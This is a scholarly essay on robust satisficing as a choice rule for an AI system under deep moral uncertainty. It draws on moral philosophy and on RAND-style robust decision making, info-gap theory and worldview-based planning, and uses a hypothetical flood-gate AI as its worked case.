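# Robust satisficing as a policy for AI under deep moral uncertainty

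## Moral uncertainty, deep uncertainty and a worked case

Robust satisficing is a rule for choosing when the chooser can list the possibilities but cannot say how likely each one is. It selects the option that is good enough across the widest range of those possibilities, even if another option would do better under a favoured guess. Planners use it for climate policy and large infrastructure, where the possibilities are future states of the world. In ethics, the possibilities would be ethical theories, such as utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. An AI system that acts for people will sometimes face a choice on which such theories disagree, and robust satisficing is one policy it could follow. The main alternatives are to weigh the theories by their probability or to act only where they agree.

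### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about ethics

Two medical cases in *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) show the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. In the first, a doctor called Susan has a patient who is equally likely to have condition A or condition C. Drug A cures condition A but kills a patient with condition C, and drug C does the reverse. Drug B almost cures either condition. Susan's difficulty would disappear if she knew which condition the patient had.

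In the second case Susan has all the empirical facts. She has one vial of medicine and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole vial would give Anne 50 units of welfare or Charlotte 100, and splitting it would give each of them 49. Susan does not know whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's or counts for nothing, and she finds the two views equally likely. If it counts fully, splitting the vial is worth 98 units, and the best option is worth 100. If it counts for nothing, splitting is worth 49, and the best option is worth 50. Giving the whole vial to either patient is right on one view and gravely wrong on the other. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be reckless of Susan not to split the vial, even though splitting is slightly wrong on both views. They infer that there must be a sense of "ought" that takes the agent's moral uncertainty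 into account.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes externalism as the view that what an agent ought to do depends on which moral principles are true and on the agent's beliefs about ordinary facts, but not on the agent's moral beliefs. Brian Weatherson argues that wanting to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, is a fetish about rightness rather than a concern for the things that matter. Elizabeth Harman argues that moral ignorance does not excuse wrongdoing, as it would if people's moral beliefs settled what they ought to do. Whatever their merit for judging people, these arguments give the designers of an AI system little guidance. Designers have to give the system some way of choosing, and no one can carry out the instruction "follow the true theory" while informed people disagree about which theory is true. An externalist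 can answer that designers who choose the wrong theory have acted wrongly, which may be true but doesn't help them decide what to build.

A person who faces a moral dilemma once or twice a year can settle it by conscience and answer for the decision afterwards. An AI agent may face the same kind of choice thousands of times, across many copies running at once, so the way it habitually breaks ties is in effect a policy. It also acts for people who disagree about ethics, most of whom had no part in choosing its values.

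This does not show that the policy has to be a formula. In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Anthropic describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. The document generally favours cultivated judgement over strict rules and decision procedures, but it accepts the rigidity of a clear procedure when errors would be so serious that people need to predict and check the system's behaviour, when there is reason to doubt the system's judgement, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. A system that decides whose land is flooded clearly meets the first condition. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says its wider aim includes skill in real decisions "in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement".

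Time pressure is another reason to settle the matter beforehand. In *Accounting for Context* (2026), the designers' credences in different ethical theories shape an AI agent's utility function (the scores it acts on) through simulated scenarios, before anyone knows the particular circumstances in which the agent will work. The paper also notes that theories which judge acts by their consequences fare badly when computing time is short. A single rule, such as fighting fires in rooms where someone is in immediate danger, needs far less calculation. An agent short of time could therefore favour one theory over another for reasons unrelated to ethics. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), on agents that may override their users' commands, calls it an open challenge to build moral considerations into agents that must act in real time, respond to instructions and cope with incomplete knowledge.

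### Choiceworthiness, credence and missing units

Choiceworthiness is how strongly an ethical theory favours an option, on that theory's own scale. Credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism thinks it somewhat more likely to be true than not.

How much arithmetic a theory allows depends on its structure. Some theories only put options in order. Others also fix the ratios between the gaps, so that one can say that the step from the worst option to the middle one is twice the step from the middle one to the best. MacAskill and colleagues call these interval-scale theories. If a function CW gives the scores of such a theory, then so does any function

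CW′(x) = k · CW(x) + c, with k greater than 0,

because stretching the scale by k and shifting it by c leaves every ratio between gaps as it was. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way, and nobody thinks that the weather changes with the thermometer.

Two theories are incommensurable when nothing fixes the size of one theory's unit against the size of the other's. Each may be precise on its own ground. But there is then no answer to the question whether a gain by the first theory is bigger or smaller than a loss by the second. (MacAskill and colleagues speak of "incomparability" when theories share neither units nor levels. Theories without a common unit might still share levels, so that an option could stand higher on one theory than another option stands on the other. They list that possibility and leave it unexamined.)

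A lack of common units between moral theories rules out certain sums, but it does not by itself rule out every justified choice. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on the incommensurability of values, Ruth Chang reserves "incommensurable" for things that no common scale of units can measure precisely and "incomparable" for things that people cannot compare at all. Incommensurable things may still be comparable, since one alternative can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units.

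A single theory can be incomplete, meaning that it leaves some pairs of options unranked, with neither better than the other and the two not equally good. For example, a theory might value both the survival of a wetland and the livelihood of a fishing village but contain no way of trading one for the other. Even someone certain that the theory is true could not use it to choose between them. Incommensurability, by contrast, arises only between theories. A utilitarian can rank every option and still have no unit in common with a believer in absolute rights. MacAskill and colleagues treat incompleteness and incommensurability as separate dimensions of the problem, and they build their main account for complete theories.

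### How deep uncertainty can go

Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003), in *Defining Uncertainty*, drew up a scale of uncertainty for analysts who use models to advise policymakers. The scale starts at determinism, the unattainable state of knowing everything exactly. Next is statistical uncertainty, which numbers describe adequately. For example, an engineer with eighty years of gauge readings can estimate the chance that a river will top its banks this winter. Under scenario uncertainty, the engineer can list what might happen but cannot assign probabilities, because nobody understands the mechanisms well enough. Rainfall in the same valley at the end of the century might be an example. Under recognised ignorance, people know neither the relationships that drive the system nor its statistics, and they have only a weak scientific basis for drawing up scenarios, but they are aware of this.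 The scale ends at total ignorance, where people are unaware of their ignorance.

The scale is useful in practice because a method that suits one level of uncertainty can fail at the next. Walker and colleagues illustrate this with examples from the history of exploration. Captain Cook could chart a course around the globe years in advance, but Lewis and Clark, heading into the unexplored western United States, knew that they would come to forks in the road without knowing where or when. On this account, very uncertain situations call for either robust plans, which succeed in a variety of circumstances, or adaptive plans, which people can easily change along the way.

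In *Tough enough?*, a philosophical study of robust satisficing as a norm for long-term policy, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) suggest adding a level between the statistical and scenario levels. It would cover cases where the evidence supports a range of probabilities, say 10 to 30 per cent, but no single figure. This level seems useful for ethics too, because a person who cannot give an exact credence in utilitarianism may still be quite sure that it is above 1 per cent.

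Planners call the lower part of the scale "deep uncertainty." One standard definition, which Mogensen and Thorstad quote from an encyclopedia of operations research, covers situations in which people can list several plausible alternatives but cannot rank them by likelihood, and worse ones in which they know only that they do not know.

All this concerns uncertainty about facts. Walker and colleagues say that they take the modellers' view, and that policymakers face a further uncertainty about how to value the outcomes, such as how to weigh environmental impacts against economic costs. Other definitions in the field include that uncertainty. Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, define deep uncertainty as a situation in which decision makers and stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on how to describe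 the system, the probabilities, or "the valuation of alternative outcomes". The definition in *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* also includes uncertainty about the relative importance of outcomes, which for the analyst becomes a choice among alternative sets of weights.

So planners already count disagreement about values as part of their problem, but their version of it is milder than the philosophers'. Planners who use a set of weights assume that everyone accepts the same list of outcomes and disagrees only about how much each should count. Ethical theories can also differ over whether outcomes are what matters. For example, if someone thinks it wrong to flood people's homes without asking them, a high weight on consent in a sum of costs and benefits would not fully capture their view.

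Taebi, Kwakkel and Kermisch (2020), in *Governing climate risks in the face of normative uncertainties*, come closer to joining the two literatures. They call it "theoretical normative uncertainty" when ethical theories give different answers to a question about risk, and "evolutionary normative uncertainty" when nobody can tell which moral norm will apply in future. Their example of the second is Dutch flood protection. After a flood in 1916, the Dutch dammed the Zuiderzee, a sea inlet, which destroyed an estuary of high ecological value and cut fishing villages off from the sea. After the 1953 flood they began closing more bays and estuaries, but by the time they reached the Eastern Scheldt, opposition was strong enough to block the plan. They settled on movable barriers that shut only when danger threatens, which cost much more than a dam. Engineers in the 1920s could not have used better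 hydrology to predict how later generations would value an estuary. Taebi and colleagues also describe "epistemic normative uncertainty", which covers morally significant gaps in knowledge and morally significant differences in how people interpret the same knowledge. More information does not reduce this uncertainty when people draw different moral conclusions from the same risk assessment or disagree about what risk is acceptable.

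Deep moral uncertainty is moral uncertainty in which the agent has neither well-founded credences in the ethical theories nor a way to convert value under one theory into value under another. It corresponds to Walker's scenario level, with a list of theories in place of a list of futures.

It is open to dispute whether anyone is ever in quite that position. One reason to think people sometimes are is that credences in ethics have no track record. According to psychological research that MacAskill and colleagues cite, people are overconfident about ordinary facts, and subjects who call themselves 98 per cent certain are wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Researchers can measure this because they can check the answers. Nobody can check how often believers in a fundamental moral principle are right, so a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism can't be tested in this way. MacAskill and colleagues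 conclude from the research that people should be less sure of their moral views, not that they should do without credences, and they add that imprecise credences would serve their purposes just as well. But they hold that the right rule depends on what information the agent has. As an analogy, they mention that one might maximise expected value when the probabilities are determinate and switch to a more cautious rule when one has no clue about them. That leaves room for a rule designed for cases in which an agent has no usable credences.

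### The flood-gate case

An AI system controls the flood gates on a river during a storm. The water has to go somewhere, there is no time to consult anyone, and the system has four options. Under A, it floods a poor, thinly populated valley without the residents' consent. Under B, it spreads the water over several districts. Under C, it floods only land whose owners have consented. Under D, it leaves the gates alone, and this option has a score like the others.

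The operators want the system to take account of three ethical theories. The first, welfare, ranks options by their total good and harm to everyone. The second, rights, evaluates options by whether the system wrongs anyone, above all by imposing serious harm without consent. The third, priority to the worst off, gives extra weight to benefits and harms to the people who have least. Suppose the system knows where the water will go under each option, so that the only uncertainty is moral.

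| Option | Welfare | Rights | Priority to the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: flood the valley without consent | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| B: spread the water over several districts | 70 | 60 | 75 |
| C: flood only consenting owners' land | 55 | 90 | 40 |
| D: leave the gates alone | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Threshold | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The numbers are invented for illustration and based on these assumptions. Flooding the valley does the least total damage because few people live there, but they are poor and nobody asked for their consent. Flooding the consenting owners' land wrongs no one, but the land is too small to take all the water. If the system does nothing, it causes no harm by its own act, but the storm does its full damage and hits the poorest districts hardest.

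Each column is in its own theory's units. Within the welfare column, it is meaningful to say that the gap between A and B (30) is twice the gap between B and C (15). Multiplying every welfare score by ten and adding seven gives A, B and C scores of 1,007, 707 and 557. The gaps become 300 and 150, still two to one, and the theory is unchanged. Its threshold, the level of choiceworthiness at which it counts an option as good enough, rises from 50 to 507. The table sets all three thresholds at 50 for convenience, which does not mean that the theories share a standard for "good enough". Because the welfare column could equally have held the larger numbers, a welfare score cannot meaningfully be added to a rights score without an exchange rate between their units.

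In a variant of the case, B scores 45 on welfare instead of 70, just below the welfare threshold, perhaps because the districts hold more homes than in the first version. The rest of the table is unchanged.

The system uses such a table differently under each of the three policies. Under robust satisficing, it takes the option with the greatest coverage, meaning the one that reaches the threshold on the largest share of the theories considered. Under maximising expected choiceworthiness, it weights each option's score on each theory by the credence in that theory and takes the option with the highest total. Under an overlap rule, it takes an option only if that option is recommended or acceptable under every theory considered.

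## Robust satisficing in climate and infrastructure planning

The planners' case for robust satisficing starts from the poor record of long-range forecasts. In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe American life in the 1990s. One correctly expected most businesses to communicate by electric transmission, while another expected productivity to rise so far that three hours would seem a long working day. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes (2003) retell the episode in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the American policy research organisation RAND. They point out that nobody in 1893 could have known which essays to believe, and they wanted a way to compare long-term plans that did not depend on picking the right forecaster.

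### The trouble with a single best guess

In standard decision analysis, planners assign a probability to every possible future, calculate each plan's probability-weighted average result (its expected value), and choose the plan with the highest average. RAND's planners accept this method when people understand the risks well. Lempert, Groves and colleagues (2006), in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*, treat robustness as a key criterion when uncertainty is deep.

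Mogensen and Thorstad take planners to worry mainly that a plan which is best under one guessed set of probabilities may be poor, or even catastrophic, under others that the evidence does not rule out. Suppose a water company must choose between two reservoir schemes. The cheap one is worth 100 if the coming decades are wet and −200 if they are dry. The expensive one is worth 60 if they are wet and 20 if they are dry. If the chance of dry decades is 10 per cent, the cheap scheme has the higher expected value, 70 against 56. At 30 per cent, it has the lower, 10 against 48, and at 40 per cent its expected value is negative. If the evidence allows any chance from 5 to 40 per cent, a company that chooses the cheap scheme based on a guess of 10 per cent gains 14 in expected value over the expensive scheme if the guess is right, but loses 38 if the true chance is 30 per cent.

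Lempert, Popper and Bankes call such plans brittle. They also object to the textbook method on political grounds. If the parties to a decision cannot agree on the assumptions, the analysis may end in deadlock, whereas a plan that does tolerably well under each party's assumptions might win their support even if they never agree on a forecast.

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, extend the argument from public policy to ordinary life. They argue that when nobody can meaningfully specify probabilities, people who hope to maximise utility may be deceiving themselves, and they propose robust satisficing as the standard of rational choice in such cases.

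The philosopher John Broome takes the opposite view of climate policy. He grants, in a passage quoted by Mogensen and Thorstad, that the evidence does not fix the probabilities, but he still recommends maximising expected value on a best estimate: "do your best with probabilities and values". This advice is stronger than the reservoir example suggests. If the chance of dry decades could be anywhere between 5 and 40 per cent, 10 per cent is an odd best estimate, and a company that took the middle of the range would choose the expensive scheme too. Part of the planners' complaint is therefore about false confidence, which a careful user of expected value can avoid. The rest applies only where no estimate in the range is better supported than those near it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change seems to think such cases are common, since it reports likelihoods as intervals and separately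 grades how confident its authors are.

Even advocates of robustness don't recommend it to everyone. Lempert, Popper and Bankes mention entrepreneurs who will risk a great deal to become very rich and may reasonably care more about the few futures with huge gains than about the many in which they would get by.

### Robust Decision Making, step by step

RAND researchers developed Robust Decision Making around the turn of the millennium. Scenario planners had long written two or three detailed stories about the future and asked how a plan would fare in each. The new method replaces these stories with hundreds or thousands of computer runs. *Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000), an early application, examines whether governments should subsidise low-emission energy technology as well as taxing carbon. Economic theory favours the tax alone unless markets fail in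 some way. A subsidy might still be worth its cost if early buyers benefit others by bringing down the price of a new technology and finding out how well it works.

Robalino and Lempert simulated a world economy in which many producers choose among high-emission energy technologies (such as coal), medium-emission ones (natural gas) and low-emission ones (renewables, biomass or new nuclear plants). The producers differ in how they weigh cost against performance and in how much they dislike risk. They learn about a technology by asking others who have used it, and its price may fall as more of them adopt it.

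The three candidate plans were a carbon tax that started at $100 a ton and rose by 5 per cent a year, a 40 per cent subsidy on low-emission technology, and a combination of the two. The plans could respond to events. The subsidy ended permanently if low-emission technology passed half the market, or if it had not reached a fifth after 15 years.

The third step is to assemble the futures. The model had more than 40 parameters, and the literature gave only a plausible range for many of them. Robalino and Lempert used a search algorithm to find 1,611 combinations of parameter values that reproduced the energy market and emissions of the mid-1990s and in which no technology went from 1 to 50 per cent of the market in under 20 years. Emissions across these futures ran from about 1 billion to more than 30 billion tons a year. Lempert, Popper and Bankes advise analysts to include doubtful futures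 at this stage, because an impossible future does little harm and they can remove it later, while omitting one that matters can ruin the result.

Then the analysts score every plan in every future. They usually measure regret, the gap between a plan and the best available plan in the same future:

Regret(j, f) = max over all plans j′ of Performance(j′, f) − Performance(j, f).

Here j is the plan under test and f is the future. If the best plan yields 92 in some future and the plan under test yields 90, its regret there is 2. A variant divides regret by the best plan's performance, since falling $100 short matters more when the best plan earns $200 than when it earns $1,000,000.

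Robalino and Lempert measured performance by the value of economic output from 1995 to 2045. About fifteen dimensions of uncertainty were too many to run in full or to interpret, so they used the 1,611 combinations to find which parameters mattered most to the spread of low-emission technology. The top four were how far prices fall with use, how much producers learn from one another, how much their preferences differ, and how much they dislike risk. Robalino and Lempert added the severity of climate damage as a fifth, held everything else at its average, and compared the plans over a grid of values for these five.

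The fifth step is to look for the conditions in which a plan fails. The tax alone did best when producers were similar, learned little from each other and did little to lower prices. When these effects were more than negligible, the combined policy did better. The subsidy alone was never viable. In one set of runs with moderate learning, price falls and climate damage, the tax did best when all producers had the same preferences, but it soon lost its lead as their preferences diverged. A varied population includes some producers who are already inclined to try something new. The subsidy persuades many of them to go ahead, and everyone else benefits from their experience.

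Robalino and Lempert introduced probabilities only at this point. They asked how likely a policymaker must think early adoption is to bring these wider benefits in order to prefer the combined policy. The threshold was odds of about 1 to 2, or a probability of about one third. A policymaker who is sure the probability is higher than that can choose the combined policy without estimating it more precisely.

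The last step is to test the result against new cases and, if it fails, to redesign the plans. Robalino and Lempert searched about 5,000 further points across the full range of parameters for cases where the tax alone did better. Apart from those already on their map, they found such cases only where there was no learning, where there was little learning and no variety of preferences, or where the cost of energy had no effect on growth. At some other points, chance variation between runs was too large to tell which plan did better.

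Lempert, Popper and Bankes make more use of redesign. Their main example is sustainable development over a century. They rejected several candidate strategies before settling on one that sets ten-year environmental milestones and adjusts policy every year to meet them, within limits on cost. This strategy did well under four ways of valuing the outcomes. They then asked a group standing in for the interested parties to think up surprises, fed these into the model, and described the bet a government would make by ignoring the few futures in which the strategy still failed.

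Robalino and Lempert's carbon-tax finding comes from a model in which producers learn by questioning others at random, which they concede is almost certainly a poor likeness of real networks. They also look for plans with low regret but set no figure below which regret counts as low. They mapped where each policy beats the other, which is not quite the same as counting the futures in which each is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad report that they found no guidance in the literature on the method about what counts as small regret, and they suppose that its users have to set their own thresholds.

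They also note that Lempert and colleagues sometimes deny that the method chooses an option at all. On that description, it reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs and leaves the choice to people. A ministry can use such a method, but the flood-gate system would still need a rule for choosing.

### Info-gap theory

Whereas Robust Decision Making starts with a wide range of futures, info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed at the Technion in Israel, starts with one best estimate and considers progressively larger departures from it. David Thorstad explains in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* that info-gap theory suits experts who will give a best guess for some quantity, such as the level of the Thames in 2100, but will not commit to a full set of probabilities.

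The robustness of an option is the largest horizon of uncertainty within which its worst outcome still meets the requirement. In symbols,

α̂(q) = max { α ≥ 0 : min over u in U(α) of R(q, u) ≥ r }.

Here q is the option, u is the uncertain quantity, and R(q, u) is how well the option performs given u. U(α) is the set of values of u within a distance α of the best estimate, and r is the minimum acceptable performance. For each option, the analyst gradually widens the horizon α until the worst outcome within U(α) falls below r. The rule selects the option with the largest α̂, meaning the one that allows the widest horizon before this happens.

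Suppose a city's best estimate is that the water will rise by 1 metre, and the city requires any wall it builds to score at least 50. A low wall scores 90 if the estimate is right and loses 10 points for every further 10 centimetres of rise. A high wall costs more and scores 70, but loses only 4 points per 10 centimetres. A smaller rise leaves both scores unchanged. The low wall falls to 50 when the estimate is 0.4 metres too low, and the high wall when it is 0.5 metres too low. The high wall is therefore more robust, although the low wall scores 20 points more if the estimate is correct. This ranking depends on the requirement, and it reverses if the city requires 60, because the low wall then has a robustness of 0.3 metres and the high wall 0.25.

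Critics object that the method searches only near the best estimate. Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, class it as a local sensitivity analysis, and Moshe Sniedovich, a longstanding critic, titled one paper on the subject *Fooled by local robustness*. In the example, a third option would be to put the riverside buildings on stilts. This wastes money and scores 45 if the water rises by less than 1.1 metres, but it scores 60 for any rise from there to 3 metres. Because the stilts fail the requirement of 50 at the best estimate, info-gap theory gives them no robustness. Yet over the whole range from 0 to 3 metres, they meet the requirement for 1.9 metres, while the high wall meets it for only 1.5.

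A defender can reply that the estimate carries information. If small errors are more likely than large ones, an option that survives larger errors will often be more likely to succeed. Ben-Haim (2016), in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, gives "proxy theorems" on when robustness can stand in for the probability of success, under conditions such as one Ben-Haim calls coherence. This seems a good reply for an engineer whose estimate comes from measurements. It helps much less when the estimate is little more than a placeholder, which matters because the theory is meant for severe uncertainty.

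Sniedovich also says that info-gap theory is an old rule under a new name, since it evaluates each horizon by its worst case. Thorstad answers that such methods are new largely in the work that comes before the final choice: building the model, searching for options and information, and deciding when to stop. This does not separately defend the rule itself. On a web page called *The satisficing vs optimizing debate*, Sniedovich adds that anyone who cares about robustness can include it in the quantity to be optimised. This fair point applies to robust satisficing in general, which maximises the number of futures in which a plan is good enough.

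### Neighbouring rules and rival measures

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" to describe a way of searching. Thorstad gives the example of a shopper who wants an apple that is ripe, unblemished, medium-sized and under three dollars a pound, and who looks at apples one at a time and buys the first that qualifies. This saves effort but may miss better apples. Robust satisficing compares options that are all in view at once, so it saves no search. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that Simon's reasons for satisficing, which are limited time and attention, cannot justify robust satisficing. Someone with unlimited time would still have to decide which plan is good enough in the most futures.

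Several older rules also don't need a single set of probabilities. An invented example with four plans and five futures shows how they differ. Higher scores are better, and a score of at least 50 is good enough.

| Plan | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Future 5 | Futures with 50 or more | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 45 |
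| X | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 55 |
| Y | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Z | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 3 | 30 | 40 |

Robust satisficing selects W, which is good enough in four futures. Maximin, which chooses the plan with the best worst case, selects Y, even though Y is never good enough. Minimax regret selects Z because Z never falls more than 40 short of the best plan.

Martin Starr's domain criterion, from the 1960s, selects X. Starr considered every way of assigning probabilities to the futures, weighted the assignments equally, and chose the plan with the highest expected value under the largest share of them. X has the highest expected value whenever futures 1 to 3 have a combined probability above 55 per cent, and this condition alone covers about 61 per cent of the assignments. Lempert has named the domain criterion as an inspiration for Robust Decision Making.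 Mogensen and Thorstad observe, however, that it favours plans that are best under many assignments, while robust satisficing favours plans that are good enough under many. Wanting a robust plan does not settle which of the two planners should count. Starr's equal weighting is also a kind of probability judgement, and any count of futures may rest on a similar, unstated one.

Minimax regret is more closely related to the RAND planners' method, which takes its measure of regret from Leonard Savage, who proposed the minimax regret rule. Lempert, Popper and Bankes list faults that Savage found in the rule. It can be so sensitive to improbable disasters that it gives unreasonable results. When a group uses it, a view counts the same however many people hold it, and members can sway the outcome by lying about how likely they think each future is.

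Planners who agree on robustness can still disagree about how to measure it. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, trace the differences between the many measures in use to a few choices. An analyst can score a plan on its own or against its rivals, can give extreme futures more or less influence, and can combine the results by their average, spread or skew. These choices can change the ranking, so calling a plan "the most robust" means little without naming the measure. If a plan in the table counts as good enough when its regret is at most 40, Z passes in all five futures and W in only two. If the limit is 30, X comes first with three. Singh and colleagues report that when one engineering team added robustness to the criteria for a city's water supply, both the set of plans on offer and the team's framing of the problem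 changed dramatically.

### Whether the methods improve decisions

Governments have used these methods for large decisions. In 2012 RAND researchers helped the US Bureau of Reclamation study the next 50 years of the Colorado River Basin, according to a profile of Lempert's work in Scientia (2018). The Thames Estuary 2100 project, which Thorstad describes, had to plan London's flood defences for a century. Walls too low would leave historic districts open to flooding, and walls too high would waste billions of pounds. Climate models could not reliably predict local conditions so far ahead, so the planners supplemented the usual analysis with ideas from the literature on deep uncertainty. These cases show that officials find the methods workable, but not that they made better choices than they would have made otherwise.

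The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from computer models. A common test case is an imaginary town that profits from activities that pollute its lake. Beyond some unknown level of pollution, the lake changes state, perhaps permanently. Singh and colleagues found that the plan with the highest expected utility did much worse on every objective when tested under deep uncertainty, while their own method produced plans that still performed well.

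Bartholomew and Kwakkel used the same lake to study how much performance is lost by seeking robustness. They compared three search methods. The first looks for plans that do well in a single reference future and then tests their robustness, the second repeats the search for several difficult futures, and the third searches for robustness from the start. Methods that gave more weight to robustness produced plans that were more robust but did worse in the reference futures. Plans that adapt over time were more robust but did not reduce this loss of performance.

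These results are useful for showing the size of a trade-off. They are weaker evidence for the methods, because the tests score plans by how well they hold up across a wide range of futures, and the robust methods are designed to find plans that do that. If the real future is close to the reference case, the town with the robust plan has paid for protection it did not need.

Lempert and colleagues have themselves written that Robust Decision Making's claim to better decisions "must be empirically tested". Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that anyone can yet test this for long-term policy, since the methods are recent and the consequences of the decisions will take decades or longer to appear. The evaluations they know of study how decision makers use and view the tools. There is plenty of evidence that conventional forecasting fails under deep uncertainty, but it doesn't favour Robust Decision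 Making over any other alternative, including ones nobody has invented yet. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the appeal of robust satisficing must rest mainly on intuitions about what makes a choice reasonable, though they don't rule out indirect evidence.

Thorstad, writing alone, defends robust methods differently. Philosophers distinguish what makes an act right from how a person should decide what to do. Even if the right acts are those with the best expected results, it may be right to act out of love for one's family, because someone who calculated at every turn would become cold and lose the family's trust. Similarly, an institution might do better by the standard of expected value if it did not try to calculate it. A full probabilistic model of a deeply uncertain problem is very expensive, and many reputable consultants refuse to build one. Simple methods can also beat complicated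 ones when data are sparse, since a complicated model tends to fit the noise in its data. On this view, robust methods are rules of thumb that suit large organisations, which have the staff and computers to run the models, decide by consultation, and face stakes high enough to justify the cost.

This defence deals with the objection that planners should just maximise expected utility, but it relies on the empirical claim that the rules of thumb usually lead to good decisions. Nobody can yet check this claim for long-term policy. The defence also supports the whole process of modelling, consultation and redesign much more than it supports the rule of counting the futures in which an option is good enough. An AI system that controls flood gates in a storm can apply that rule, but only its designers could carry out the rest of the process, and they would have to do so beforehand.

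## Robust satisficing applied to ethical theories

Planners have for some time wanted plans that hold up under different values as well as in different futures. At RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes defined a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of futures "using different value measures". They calculated regret separately under each measure, so nobody has to say how large a gain by one standard makes up for a loss by another. This makes the method a natural starting point for incommensurable ethical theories, although they designed it for ordinary policy disputes. They advised analysts to search for combinations of futures and values under which a plan does badly, so that the people who adopt the plan know which values they have in effect treated as unimportant.

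Mogensen and Thorstad mention this part of the definition but leave it out of their study for simplicity. Their defence of robust satisficing therefore covers only uncertainty about facts, and anyone who wants to apply it to ethics has to check which of their arguments still work.

### Three worldviews and a lake

Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, varied values and facts together. They returned to the imaginary town that profits from polluting its lake, this time with three groups of people who define the problem differently. The groups come from cultural theory, a body of social science on why societies disagree about risk. According to *World Views*, an online table, hierarchists think nature tolerates disturbance within limits, favour control and value stability; egalitarians think nature is fragile, favour prevention and value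 equality; and individualists think nature is robust, favour adaptation and value growth.

Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte (2023), in *Value personas based quantitative decision support*, describe how the model represents these differences. A worldview fixes some of the lake's properties, the form that regulation takes, and the outcomes that matter. Hierarchists and individualists adapt their regulation to events. At time t, its strength is

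l = b(xₜ − x*) + cWₜ,

where xₜ is the current level of pollution, x* is the target level, and Wₜ is a warning that the lake is close to tipping. The numbers b and c determine how strongly the town reacts to pollution and to warnings. The alternative is a fixed level of regulation, l = a. The town can also pay to train workers for jobs in a new, separate sector. Possible outcomes include the share of time for which the lake is healthy, the worst pollution, total economic output, unemployment and inequality. Each worldview treats some of these as limits that a policy must respect and others as quantities to maximise or minimise.

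Lempert and Turner solved the problem separately for each worldview, using a computer search that tested policies on many random histories of the lake. The resulting policies produced total output between about 350 and 530 in the model's units. The egalitarian worldview yielded a range of efficient policies, and the hierarchist policies reacted more strongly to warnings than to current pollution levels.

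Lempert and Turner then scored each worldview's policies from the standpoint of the other two and presented the results in a "utopia–dystopia matrix". The town gets a utopia when it adopts a worldview's preferred policy and that worldview turns out to be right, and a dystopia when the world instead works as another worldview describes. They used the matrix to reframe the problem and to look for adaptive policies that each group could accept for its own reasons.

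The flood-gate table contains a small matrix of this kind. The best option is A under welfare, C under rights, and B under priority to the worst off. If the system chooses A and the rights theory is true, it scores 10 out of a possible 90. If it chooses B, it scores 70 out of a possible 100 under welfare and 60 out of a possible 90 under rights. Of these three options, only B does tolerably well under all three theories.

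One weakness of the analogy is that worldviews differ in factual beliefs as well as values, while in the flood-gate case the system knows where the water will go and only the ethical theory varies. Lempert and Turner define a worldview as including "a correlated set of values, beliefs, and policy preferences", so an egalitarian and an individualist disagree about how much pollution the lake can take as well as about what economic growth is worth. When a policy does badly in the matrix, the cause may be a mistake about the lake or a disagreement about growth, and more measurements could settle only the first.

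### Responses and a follow-up with 49 sets of values

*On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues* (Linnerooth-Bayer, 2021), one of the commentaries the journal published on the study, praises the decision to keep the worldviews apart. It argues that people who change their minds during a consultation typically change them back when they return to their colleagues and friends. A compromise that asks nobody to give up their values should therefore last longer.

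Linnerooth-Bayer had helped to run such a process in a small Italian town threatened by landslides. Over three years, the organisers interviewed 43 people and grouped their views into three accounts of the problem. Supporters of the first blamed industrial development on the mountain and favoured trails, parks and organic gardens. Supporters of the second blamed heavier rain and wanted at least some concrete barriers and holding ponds. Supporters of the third thought that money was the main constraint, and that a cost-benefit analysis might justify moving the few households most at risk. Each group revised its account and worked out a preferred plan with technical experts, and the groups then negotiated a joint package. Linnerooth-Bayer thinks that Lempert and Turner's matrix would have helped in the negotiation, but wonders whether sophisticated tools like this might keep ordinary people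 out of the discussion.

The Italian case is encouraging evidence that people can compromise while keeping their values, but it gives less support for leaving the compromise to a machine, because the residents wrote the accounts and reached the agreement themselves. An AI system that looks for an option acceptable under several theories can at best predict what people would agree to.

Stern (2021), in *On Modeling Worldviews in Quantitative Decision Support*, objected to the three ready-made worldviews. Stern argued that analysts should first ask the people involved about their concerns and then build models to address them. The extra complexity of Lempert and Turner's models also makes them harder to understand and trust. A similar objection applies to a list of ethical theories. Designers who load a system with utilitarianism, a theory of rights and a theory of priority may miss something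 that matters a great deal to people in the valley, such as whether anyone warned them.

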